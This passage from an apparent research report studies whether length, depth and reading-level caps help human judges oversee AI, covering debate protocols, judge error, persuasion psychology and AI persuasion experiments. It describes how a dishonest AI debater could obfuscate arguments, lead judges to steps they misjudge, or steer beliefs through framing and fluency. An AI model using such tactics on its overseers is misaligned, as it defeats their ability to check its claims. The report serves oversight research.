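A length cap would make this debate impossible. Alice has to write about a million bits, and Bob needs all of her working to find the error, but a 750-character message holds only about 6,000 bits. The definition of debate query complexity doesn't limit how much the debaters write.

The number 23 is also small because everyone knows the circuit in advance, including what each gate should do. Ordinary arguments have no such agreed structure, and checking a single step of a medical argument might take a specialist all afternoon. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether debates between real language models would need as little reading as the theory predicts.

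Finally, the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob will find any error. In the million-gate example, he would need only enough to recompute each gate and compare his results with Alice's. The assumption matters when Alice's full working would be too long to write.

### Writing everything out or expanding on demand

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains an earlier method, doubly-efficient debate, which applies cross-examination to tasks that involve human judgment. In one example, a researcher asks an AI to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The AI must leave out studies with clear flaws, and a person has to judge which flaws are clear. One debater, Alice, therefore writes out every step of the review, including her prediction of what a person would say at each one. The other debater, Bob, disputes one step,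 and a person rules on it. The person makes only one judgment, however many the full review requires, and the honest debater needs only a little more computation than the task itself.

Obfuscation is not a problem here, because Bob can go through the same steps and see where Alice departed from them. But Alice has to break everything down into steps that a person can judge, and there may be far too many of them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) compares this to making a programmer document every piece of code so fully that the documentation already answers any plausible criticism.

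Expanding only the disputed steps would take much less writing. Suppose an AI solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 smaller steps to justify to a person. Writing everything out would take a million steps. If Alice expands only the one step Bob picks, she writes 2,000. But this relies on Bob picking the right step. If the argument is obfuscated, he might have to ask for all 1,000 expansions, which brings the total back to a million.

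One possible fix is for Bob to test copies of Alice with questions whose answers he already knows. In the RSA example, he could multiply two primes of his own choosing and ask a fresh copy of Alice which ranges contain a factor. If the copy claims that none do, he can tell that the claim is false. But the test questions must look just like the real ones, and Bob can't always make such questions. For some proof-of-work puzzles, which cryptographers design to be laborious, producing even one solved example is hard.

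### Estimating where the flaw might be

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Bob no longer has to find the false step. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim until a human judgment settles it in the last round. Alice earns rewards for correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors, including inconsistencies from one round to the next.

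Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that each is 90% likely to be true but that they are not all true. Whichever one Alice disputes is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, he is off by at most 1 point. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so it is very small. Under the older rules she could win because Bob didn't know where the flaw was, but now she does badly because she doesn't know either.

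Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that against any dishonest Alice there is a Bob who does well on average without using vastly more computation than she does. But their bound on Bob's size depends heavily on how many subclaims Alice may use at once. Dividing each claim into ten parts instead of two multiplies the bound by about 84 million. The proof also doesn't show how to train such a Bob, because it constructs him using the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. Because the guarantee is an average over many questions, the judge may still be wrong about a particular one.

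The new rules make things harder for an honest Alice. Bob can attack a sound argument by lowering his estimates of many subclaims slightly, without being far wrong about any of them. To be sure of winning, Alice needs an argument that is stable, meaning that small errors in its parts have only a limited effect on its conclusion. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, then

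probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. To reverse the result, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. This gives ρ = 4. For a conclusion that needs all of 99 steps, ρ is 99, because it can be certain that one step is wrong even though each has only a 1-in-99 chance of being the one.

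If every argument available to Alice is unstable, she can lose even when both debaters know she is right. Bob can defeat false arguments without the stability condition, so the condition makes the method less useful but not less safe. A depth cap also rejects some true arguments to protect the judge. But prover-estimator debate would accept a very large argument if it rested on plenty of independent evidence. A depth cap would accept a short argument even if it was fragile.

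Mathematical proofs are a problem for this method because they usually need every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and debate only the rest. The first version of their paper, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and they are now coauthors.

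### How many levels a judge can afford

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a simpler method for the same kind of argument. Alice again divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can win immediately by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, so he doesn't need to know which one is false. The debate then moves on to the subclaim he picked.

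Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support a method and that the majority should decide. If most of the papers are actually against it, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so checking one of the 66 at random would expose an error at least a quarter of the time. If she claims that only 50 of the 99 support it, a single error would reverse the result, and a random check might find it only 2% of the time. Bob can reject that argument as too sensitive to a single error, even if its conclusion is true.

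When the debate has several levels, these chances multiply. If ρ is at most 4 at every level, one debate exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/4 to the power of the number of levels. The table shows what this means when each claim has 99 subclaims:

| Levels | Claims at the lowest level | Minimum chance that one debate exposes a false answer | Debates needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
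| 1 | 99 | 25% | 11 |
| 2 | 9,801 | 6.25% | 47 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 1.6% | 191 |
| 5 | 9.5 billion | 0.1% | 3,067 |

Three thousand human judgments are few compared with 9.5 billion claims, but each additional level multiplies the number of judgments by about four. An overseer using this method would therefore still want to limit the number of levels. If every subclaim has to be true, ρ is 99 and the method requires no fewer judgments than checking them all.

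Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one holds for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for either side whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no other method can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, which it can consult but not look inside. For an argument with five levels and a ρ of 4 throughout, a method that is right at least 95% of the time needs at least 922 judgments, including any that Bob makes himself by consulting the same black box. The 23-bit result counts only what the judge reads, not Bob's own work, so the two results don't contradict each other.

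A similar condition appears when there is no opponent. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) note that debate needs two equally able AIs, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. They design proofs in which a judge questions a single AI and checks some of its answers. One version works if the final result would stay the same even if a small share of the human judgments were wrong. The smaller that share, the more judgments the judge has to check. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for every computation. If the result depends on each of many unpredictable judgments, the judge has to check them all. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

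### Judges who make mistakes

In these theorems about debate, a person's judgment on a small enough question is correct by definition. Zhang and colleagues drop that assumption in their model of a person questioning a single AI. Each further check makes the person less likely to accept a false claim, but it also gives a true claim another chance to be rejected, because the AI may answer badly or the person may make a mistake.

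A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a judge assesses each step correctly 99% of the time, makes mistakes independently, and rejects an argument if any step looks wrong. (The 99% is invented.)

| What the judge reads | Accepts a true argument | Rejects an argument with one false step |
|---|---|---|
| All of a 20-step argument | 82% | 99% |
| All of a 1,000-step argument | 0.004% | Almost 100% |
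| 20 random steps out of 1,000 | 82% | 20% |
| One step out of 1,000, chosen by an opponent who knows the flaw | 99% | 99% |
| One step out of 1,000, chosen by an opponent who is guessing | 99% | 1% |

Even a judge with unlimited time would gain nothing by reading the long argument in full, because they would find fault with nearly every true argument of that length. A reading budget gives the best results if the opponent can find the flaw and the worst if it can't. The depth cap does fairly well without an opponent, but only for conclusions that 20 steps can establish.

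Zhang and colleagues calculate how many checks a person should make. In one of their examples, a reviewer starts out 98.5% reliable and gets slightly worse with each check, and a properly done check exposes a false claim 80% of the time. To keep false acceptances to 10% and false rejections to 20%, the reviewer should make between two and eleven checks. Some tasks have no workable number of checks. A conference schedule with 100 requirements would need more than 300 successful random checks to keep false acceptances to 5%, if the organizer does each check properly 90% of the time. Checking each requirement once would take only 100 checks, but the budget in the example is 20 checks.

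Smaller checks might also be easier to do well. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, a reviewer has to decide whether a matrix multiplication is correct. Five small random checks keep false acceptances below 3.3%, while redoing the whole multiplication with the same total effort allows up to 6.2%. But this advantage depends on how mentally demanding each task is, which they had to assume. If they halve the assumed difficulty of the full multiplication, redoing it meets their targets too.

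Nobody has tested whether people can do these checks as reliably as the guarantees require. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their assessments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

The proofs' guarantees hold only if the judge remains reliable against an AI that exploits the judge's weaknesses, so a good average success rate would not be enough. An AI could learn which steps people tend to misjudge and lead the judge to those, or give accurate answers in a form that is hard to check. An experiment with cooperative AIs would not show that the judge is reliable in these cases.

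An AI may be able to influence a judge even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that an AI can often choose which true claims to present, in what order and with what framing, and could use that freedom to affect what the judge believes about some other matter. In a version of cross-examination where one debater, Alice, reports a probability in each round, they find that she can change her reports slightly without hurting her chances of winning. The amount of information she conveys this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A cap on the number of rounds would limit this directly, but a reading budget would prevent it only if the judge left the rest of the transcript unread.

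## Psychology experiments on mental load, argument count and easy reading

The previous calculations assumed that the judge had a fixed chance of error at each step. A real person's chance of error also depends on how much they are trying to keep in mind, how much they care about the answer, and how easy the text is to read. Psychologists have studied these influences since the 1970s, often by giving students short arguments about university policy. They usually measured how much the students agreed with an argument and seldom measured whether they reached a correct verdict, so the results are better evidence about steering than about informativeness.

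### How much a reader can hold in mind

Working memory is the small store of information a person keeps active while thinking. The psychologist Nelson Cowan reviewed experiments on its size in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) and concluded that adults can typically hold about four chunks. A chunk is anything the person already knows as a unit. The letters F, B, I, C, I, A are two chunks to most Americans, but six to someone who has never heard of the FBI or the CIA.

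John Sweller's cognitive load theory builds on this limit. In *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988), he argued that students who are searching for a solution have little capacity left to learn from the problem. The theory now distinguishes intrinsic load, which depends on how many things a person must consider at once to understand the subject, from extraneous load, which comes from poor presentation. A length cap can reduce extraneous load if the AI responds by cutting digressions. If it cuts a premise instead, the load may increase because the reader has to supply the missing premise.

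Neither word count nor the number of reasoning steps measures intrinsic load well. Suppose an argument has 30 steps, and each one follows from the previous result and one fact that the reader can look up. The reader never has to keep more than three items in mind at once. Now suppose an AI recommends a drug dose in two steps, and the first requires the reader to weigh six items together: the patient's weight, age, kidney function, liver function, allergies and other medicines. A cap of two steps would reject the first argument and allow the second, although the second is probably harder to check.

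Capping the number of facts each step may draw on would fit the theory better. But Cowan's figure of four comes mostly from memory tests, and a judge can reread a written explanation or take notes, so four facts per step would be a rough guide at best. The right number also depends on the reader. A kidney specialist may see three of the six facts as one familiar pattern. *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (Kalyuga, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) described how detailed guidance that helps beginners can hold experts back, because experts must work through material they already know.

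### What distraction does to strong and weak arguments

Petty, Wells and Brock tested how mental load affects persuasion in *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda* (1976). Students listened to a recorded message about tuition at their university while noting where an X flashed on a screen. Depending on the student, the X flashed 0, 4, 12 or 20 times a minute. Some students heard strong arguments and others heard weak ones.

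The more distracted the students were, the more they agreed with the weak arguments and the less they agreed with the strong ones. Petty and his coauthors attributed this to the flashes interrupting the students' thoughts. People who listen closely mostly think of objections to a weak argument and reasons to agree with a strong one, so interrupting them makes a weak argument more persuasive and a strong one less so.

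If strong arguments are usually the true ones, this supports caps. In the report's opening example, the value of the cap depended on p, the share of cases in which the AI argues for the truth. A cap that relieved an overloaded judge would improve accuracy at any p, because it would help the judge with true and false arguments alike. However, shortening an explanation may remove part of the message, whereas switching off the flashes on a screen does not.

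Distraction does not always make a weak argument more persuasive. *The effects of inoculation, distraction and sensory deprivation on attitude change*, a 1976 thesis from the University of British Columbia, found that distraction failed to increase persuasion when the message attacked a cultural truism, a belief so widely shared that people have rarely heard anyone dispute it. The thesis concludes that this fits the idea that distraction works by disrupting counterarguments. People who have never had to defend a belief have few counterarguments for distraction to disrupt.

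A short explanation may protect an overseer who knows little about the subject no better than a long one. If the overseer couldn't have thought of an objection anyway, the long explanation doesn't prevent one. Mental load matters most for judges who could find the flaw if they had the chance to think.

Such judges might benefit as much from extra time as from a shorter text. In a later experiment, distraction no longer changed how much argument strength mattered when people had more time to think about the message. The extra time also made them rely less on their mood. People who evaluate chatbot answers seem to have the same difficulty under load. In another study, as evaluators' tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and let through wrong answers that were well written.

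### Counting arguments instead of weighing them

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo explained results like these by distinguishing two routes to persuasion. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, they propose that people who are willing and able to think about an argument take the central route and judge it on its merits. People who lack the motivation or the ability take the peripheral route and rely on simple cues, such as who is speaking. Petty and Cacioppo compare them to a student who has not learned the material for a multiple-choice exam and falls back on rules, such as that "a" is rarely the correct answer.

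People can use the length of an argument to judge its strength. They may have noticed that good cases tend to be longer and more detailed than bad ones, and Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) suggest in *Access to attitude-relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* that they learn from this a rule that "length implies strength".

Petty and Cacioppo tested the idea in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984). They varied involvement, meaning how much the issue mattered to the students personally. In experiments of this type, some students read about a change that would soon affect their own university, and others read about one that would happen somewhere else or in ten years.

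In the first of the two 1984 experiments, students read three strong arguments, three weak ones, or all six. The uninvolved students agreed most when they read all six, so adding weak arguments to strong ones made the case more convincing to them. The involved students agreed no more with all six than with the three strong arguments alone. In the second experiment, students read three or nine arguments that were either all strong or all weak. The number of arguments mattered more to the uninvolved students, and the quality mattered more to the involved ones.

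For an uninvolved judge, a cap on the number of arguments would remove a cue that has little to do with the truth. It would also stop an AI from gaining by padding its case. Such gains may partly explain why models told to include more facts change people's attitudes more. For an involved judge, the same cap could do harm. An AI with a poor case and room for nine arguments may have to use some bad ones, which an attentive judge will notice, but an AI limited to three can leave out its worst. Some researchers have proposed that weak arguments dilute strong ones for involved readers. Early tests of this had mixed results, but an experiment that varied the numbers of strong and weak arguments separately found clear support for it.

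### How well the result holds up

Other experiments on the number of arguments have given different results. In Chaiken (1980), students read either six arguments or two, from a speaker who was likable or unlikable. Involved students changed their opinions more when they read six. Uninvolved students were swayed by the speaker's likability, but not clearly by the number of arguments. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* describes a test with nine or three arguments of moderate quality, in which some students became involved by voting on questions for their own final examination. Neither involvement nor the number of arguments had a significant effect.

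| Experiment | Arguments compared | Uninvolved students | Involved students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaiken, first experiment | 6 or 2 | No clear difference | More persuaded by 6 |
| Petty and Cacioppo, first experiment | 3 strong and 3 weak, or the 3 strong alone | More persuaded by 6 | No clear difference |
| Petty and Cacioppo, second experiment | 9 or 3, all strong or all weak | More persuaded by 9 | Quality mattered more than number |
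| *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* | 9 or 3, of moderate quality | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The mention of an examination may explain the null result, because it could have made every student read carefully, including those meant to be uninvolved. Chaiken's result is harder to reconcile with the 1984 experiments, but she created involvement differently, by telling students that they would later discuss the topic. Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, classify this as a concern with the impression a person makes on others, which they distinguish from having a stake in the outcome.

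Their meta-analysis of the available experiments found that people with a stake in the outcome were more persuaded by strong arguments than other people were and, "somewhat inconsistently", less persuaded by weak ones. People concerned with the impression they would make were slightly less persuaded in general. People for whom the issue touched on deeply held values were also less persuaded.

Telling overseers that a colleague will review their verdicts may mostly make them cautious, and so harder to persuade, whether the conclusion is true or false. Giving them a stake in being correct seems more likely to make them attend to the quality of the argument. Overseers most need protection from weak arguments, but the evidence that involvement provides it is less consistent than the evidence that involvement makes people respond to strong ones.

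A later dissertation, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, calls the earlier results "somewhat unstable" and suggests that a personal stake leads to unbiased reading only when people have few existing ideas about the topic. Its two experiments gave this some support. If this is right, overseers with firm views may use their extra effort to defend those views. The broader pattern has stronger support. Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects, cited in Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, found that argument quality matters more when people think carefully about a message.

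### Cues that fit under any cap

Limiting the number of arguments doesn't remove the other cues that people with little stake in an issue rely on. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) gave students a proposal to require a comprehensive exam for graduation. The researchers told some students that the proposal came from a high-school class and others that it came from a national commission led by a professor. The students' attitudes depended mainly on the source's expertise if the exam would start in ten years, and mainly on the quality of the arguments if it would start the following year. An AI can invoke expertise in a few words, such as "Most cardiologists agree".

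A second experiment by Chaiken came close to testing a very tight cap on the number of arguments. Students read either one argument from a likable speaker or five from an unlikable one. The one argument persuaded the uninvolved students more. A chatbot limited to a single argument could still be friendly, which may be enough to persuade a judge who isn't paying much attention.

Some psychologists doubt that people switch between two routes. Stiff, in *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, prefers a model by Daniel Kahneman in which attention is limited but increases with effort. On this view, a judge who is working hard might respond to flattery or expertise while also assessing the arguments.

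Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) raise an objection that is more favourable to caps. They argue that people use every kind of evidence in the same way, and that the earlier experiments mixed up the kind of evidence with its length. The information about the source was usually a line or two, while the arguments filled a page, which they say is why uninvolved people relied on the source. When they made the source information long and complicated, it had more effect on involved people, and uninvolved people responded to the quality of arguments that were brief. If they are right, a short explanation could lead even an uninterested judge to consider its content. Supporters of the two-route model dispute this reading, partly because their theory already allows the same information to work as a cue in one setting and as an argument in another.

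### Strong arguments are not necessarily true

A more serious problem with applying these experiments to oversight is that Petty and Cacioppo chose their arguments by testing them on people. An argument counted as strong if people who thought about it had mostly favourable thoughts, and weak if their thoughts were mostly unfavourable. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) cites O'Keefe's criticism that this makes the main prediction hard to refute. If attentive readers were not more persuaded by the "strong" arguments, a researcher could conclude that the arguments had not been strong.

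Under this definition, a strong argument also doesn't have to be true, or even well supported. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* reports that the experiments combined how convincingly an argument shows that something will happen with how desirable that result would be. "The examination will raise your starting salary" may count as strong because students want higher salaries, even if there is little reason to believe it. For this reason, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken varied the two properties separately in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*.

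So careful reading protects a judge only against arguments that look bad on inspection. An AI that learns to win over its judges would tend to produce false arguments that look good. These count as strong arguments in the experiments, so reducing the judge's mental load would make them more persuasive. The optimistic reading of the distraction study, that reducing load helps the judge whatever the value of p, therefore applies to false arguments that look bad but may fail for those that look good.

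### Raising a readability score without changing a claim

A reading-level cap changes the wording of an explanation but not the number of arguments, so the experiments on argument count provide little evidence about such a cap. The usual measure of reading level, the Flesch reading-ease score, depends only on the average number of words per sentence and syllables per word.

Take this sentence: "Engineers inspected all the valves again on Monday after lunch, and they noticed no damage to any of the seals." It has 20 words and 30 syllables, or 1.5 syllables per word. Replacing the comma with a full stop and giving "and" a capital letter makes two sentences of 10 words each. The scores are

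one sentence: 206.835 − 1.015 × 20 − 84.6 × 1.5 = 59.6

two sentences: 206.835 − 1.015 × 10 − 84.6 × 1.5 = 69.8

The score has risen by ten points, but the claims and the words are unchanged. An AI could get the same increase by removing 12 syllables from every 100 words, for example by changing "utilize" to "use" six times.

Some ways of raising a readability score change the content. "The alarm stayed silent because the sensor failed" makes a causal claim that a judge could check. Splitting it into "The alarm stayed silent. The sensor failed." raises the score but leaves the reader to guess whether the two events are connected. Davison and Kantor's *On the Failure of Readability Formulas to Define Readable Texts* (1982) compared passages with versions that editors had adapted for weaker readers. It concluded that shortening sentences to suit a formula could make a passage harder to follow,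 because it removed the words that showed how ideas were related. In an AI's explanation, those words often express the reasoning that the overseer is supposed to assess.

### When easy reading makes people too confident

A reading-level cap that makes text easier to read could also make it more persuasive, because of what Rainer Bromme, Lisa Scharrer and colleagues call the easiness effect. In *The Seduction of Easiness* (2012), they gave people without medical training easy or difficult versions of texts that argued for medical claims. Those who read the easy versions agreed more with the claims, relied more on their own judgment of them, and felt less need for an expert.

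The team later repeated the comparison with published articles. In *When Science Becomes Too Easy* (2017), lay readers read some articles written for the public and others written for specialists. They agreed more with the claims in the popular articles and were more confident in their own judgments of those claims. Popular articles differ from specialist ones in other ways, and may for instance contain fewer caveats, so this study alone does not show that easy wording caused these effects. The earlier experiments are better evidence for that, because the researchers wrote the different versions themselves.

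A likely explanation is that readers confuse understanding a claim with being able to tell whether it is true. A person can understand the sentence "This drug halves the risk of a stroke" without being able to judge the trial behind it. When the language is technical, readers at least notice that they lack the expertise to judge the claim.

Agreement is not always a mistake, of course. Suppose easy wording leads a judge to accept 10 more explanations in every 100, whether they are true or false (again, the numbers are invented). The judge then gains 10 percentage points of accuracy when the AI argues for the truth and loses 10 when it argues for a falsehood. Overall,

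change in accuracy = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 percentage points

At p = 0.9 the judge gains 8 points, and at p = 0.2 the judge loses 6. The length cap in the opening example had the opposite pattern, helping only when p was low enough. A reading-level cap with this effect would help people who use a reliable AI and harm people who use an unreliable one, who most need protection. If accepting a falsehood is three times as bad as rejecting a truth, easy wording does net harm whenever p is below 0.75.

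The calculation leaves out readers' reduced interest in asking an expert. This may be the worse problem for an overseer, since a specialist might have caught errors the overseer missed. It is also easier to fix, because a company can require specialist review of certain claims whether or not the overseer feels a need for it.

### Fluent text and fluent chatbots

Easy wording is one source of processing fluency, the feeling that something is easy to take in. People tend to treat that feeling as a sign of truth even when its cause is irrelevant. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to call the easy-to-read statements true. Because the wording was identical in both cases, limiting its length or complexity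 could not have prevented this effect.

Making explanations slightly hard to read, so that people slow down and think, doesn't seem to make their answers more accurate. Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues reported an experiment in *Overcoming Intuition* (2007) that suggested it did. They gave 40 Princeton students three trick questions in either a clear font or a faint, small one. With the clear font, 90% of the students got at least one question wrong, compared with 35% with the poor font. But when Meyer, Frederick and colleagues pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015), they found that the poor font made people slightly slower but had no effect on the number of correct answers. The trouble with easy text is therefore not a reason for overseers to ask for difficult text.

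Chatbots write fluently whether or not they are right. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that fluency and coherence are among the main reasons people trust chatbots, along with apparent social presence, consistency and convenience. People who get prompt, confident and consistent answers come to expect reliability, even if they cannot verify any of the answers. The argument draws on earlier research, not a new experiment. The evidence on fluency alone is mixed. In a comparison of human and language-model texts, readers found the models' texts clearer and more engaging but did not rate them as more competent or trustworthy.

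A conversational manner may increase trust more than clear prose does. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar on whether a conversational chatbot makes people more likely to trust misinformation. The more conversational the chatbot was, the less its users applied their usual suspicion that machines lack human intuition and judgment, and the more they trusted it, even when the information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". A length cap might remove some of the small talk, but a reading-level cap would hardly affect it, since friendly conversation already uses short words and sentences. Liao and Sundar found that a tool for verifying the chatbot's information made users more sceptical.

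### Fitting the cap to the judge

Of the possible caps, this research most strongly supports limiting the number of separate arguments for judges who are tired, hurried or indifferent. Even then, the experiments on argument count conflict, and such judges will still respond to a confident or friendly tone. For judges who know the subject and have time to think, the limit could backfire by letting the AI hide its weakest arguments. These judges would do better to let the AI present its whole case and then spend their time on a few points, much as a reading budget requires. Giving judges more time and no other tasks would also help, without removing any information.

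Word limits are a cruder tool, because they help the judge if the AI cuts repetition but make the judge's work harder if the AI cuts premises. A limit on depth has a similar weakness, since two steps that each combine six facts can be harder to follow than a long series of simple steps.

The findings count most clearly against capping reading level as a guard against persuasion. An AI can meet the usual readability formula without changing its claims, and when the text is actually easier to read, readers tend to agree with it more and feel less need for an expert. Plain language is still useful because a judge has to understand an explanation to check it. But an overseer who asks for plain language should have someone qualified check the claims, including the ones that seem obvious.

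## Experiments that measure how AI changes opinions

In most of those psychology experiments, students read or heard arguments that researchers had prepared. A chatbot composes its arguments during the conversation, answers objections, and can produce a page of text in a second, so a cap might affect it differently. Several teams have now run large experiments in which people talk with an AI that tries to change their minds, and one team also limited how much the AI could write.

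### A chatbot held to human length

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader who argued for it, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes and had six turns, each consisting of a message from the participant and a reply. The team measured persuasion against a control group that chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

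The AI systems shifted opinions by an average of 13.9 points. The strongest human persuaders, 56 elite debaters including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen their topics and researched them beforehand. After practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place, 43 of these debaters shifted opinions by 9.7 points.

The team then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds over each, whereas the unconstrained AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. With the limits in place, the AI's replies averaged 55 words and arrived after about 92 seconds. Its effect on opinions fell by 4.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5), which made it about as persuasive as the coached debaters.

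The team set reply length by prompt, but the models followed the instruction only loosely. To keep the average close to the debaters', the team changed each model's target every day. For example, if the goal was 51 words and a model had averaged 60 by the halfway point, its new target would be 42. The limit therefore applied to average length, and individual replies could exceed it. An overseer who needed a firm limit would have to cut long replies short or send them back, which might affect persuasion differently.

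### How much of the effect remained

The averages that Hackenburg and colleagues report allow a rough comparison of what the AI lost. The claim count is the number of fact-checkable statements it made in a conversation. (The words per conversation, the claims per 100 words and the 9.7 points are calculations from the other figures.)

| | Unconstrained AI | Constrained AI | Constrained as a share of unconstrained |
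|---|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | 294 | 55 | 19% |
| Turns per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 | 98% |
| Words per conversation | about 1,900 | about 350 | 18% |
| Claims per conversation | 37 | 12 | 32% |
| Claims per 100 words | 1.9 | 3.4 | 176% |
| Effect on opinions, in points | 13.9 | 9.7 | 70% |

When the AI used over 80% fewer words, its persuasive effect fell by less than a third. Allowing for the uncertainty in the 4.2-point drop, about 60% to 80% of the effect remained.

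Part of the reason is that the AI wrote more densely, using about 29 words per claim instead of 52. That left less room for sources and context, so a judge who wanted to check the claims might have found each one harder to assess, even though there were fewer.

The claims that the AI dropped also seem to have mattered less than the ones it kept. If persuasion had fallen in proportion to the claim count, the constrained AI would have shifted opinions by only 4.5 points. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the team found that persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the claim count. Each doubling added about 2.6 points, judging by the two AI results. At that rate, an AI limited to six claims would still shift opinions by about 7 points, half of the original effect. This is an extrapolation, since the team tested only one level of constraint, but it suggests that a cap would have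 to be very low to remove most of the effect.

### What else changed besides length

The team made the replies shorter and slower at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the 4.2 points came from length. Participants who waited a minute and a half for each reply had time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less opportunity to argue back. If the delay accounts for most of the 4.2 points, an overseer could get the same protection by slowing the AI down, without removing any information.

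The delay could also have made the AI more persuasive. Participants rated the constrained AI 7.5 points more humanlike on a 100-point scale, and they may have trusted it more for that reason. In that case, shortening the replies without slowing them would have reduced persuasion by more than 4.2 points. Testing all four combinations of short or long and fast or slow replies would separate the effects of length and delay.

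The participants' other ratings suggest that the constraint mainly removed information. Ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much participants had learned each fell by about 12 points. Ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much.

A more serious limitation for oversight is that participants gave opinions on policy questions, which had no correct answers to check them against. Someone whose opinion changed less under the cap may have avoided being misled or may have missed a good argument. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a cap reduces steering, but it doesn't tell us whether a cap makes verdicts more accurate.

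An overseer's verdict is also an action, such as approving a piece of software, and persuasion may affect actions differently from opinions. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. The team did not run a constrained version of this experiment. They cite earlier work in which conversations full of information, which shift attitudes most, were less effective at getting people to take political action. If approving something is more like donating than holding an opinion, a cap that works by reducing the number of claims may protect an overseer less than the 4.2 points suggest.

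### Claims, true and false

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI persuades better than people because it can make more claims. When they controlled for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. The researchers cannot say why claims persuade. Each one may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include something the listener cares about, or listeners may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, as the uninvolved students in the 1984 experiments seemed to.

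The number of claims only partly explains persuasiveness, though. Coaching raised the debaters' average by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about three claims to fewer than five. The coached debaters were as persuasive as the constrained AI, which made 12. They must have been doing something else well, and an AI that learned to do the same could be more persuasive under a cap than this one was.

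The link between claims and persuasion also appears in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger project. In it, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. The team told the models to use different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The most effective instruction, to provide facts and evidence, shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could.

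Across strategies, the team found that each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. In the constrained experiment, the AI made 25 fewer claims, and persuasion fell by only about 0.17 points per claim. Diminishing returns could explain the difference, since conversations in the earlier project averaged only 5.6 claims. Neither figure isolates the effect of a single claim. The team randomly assigned the strategies, not the number of claims, and the strategies differed in other ways. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76 but uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

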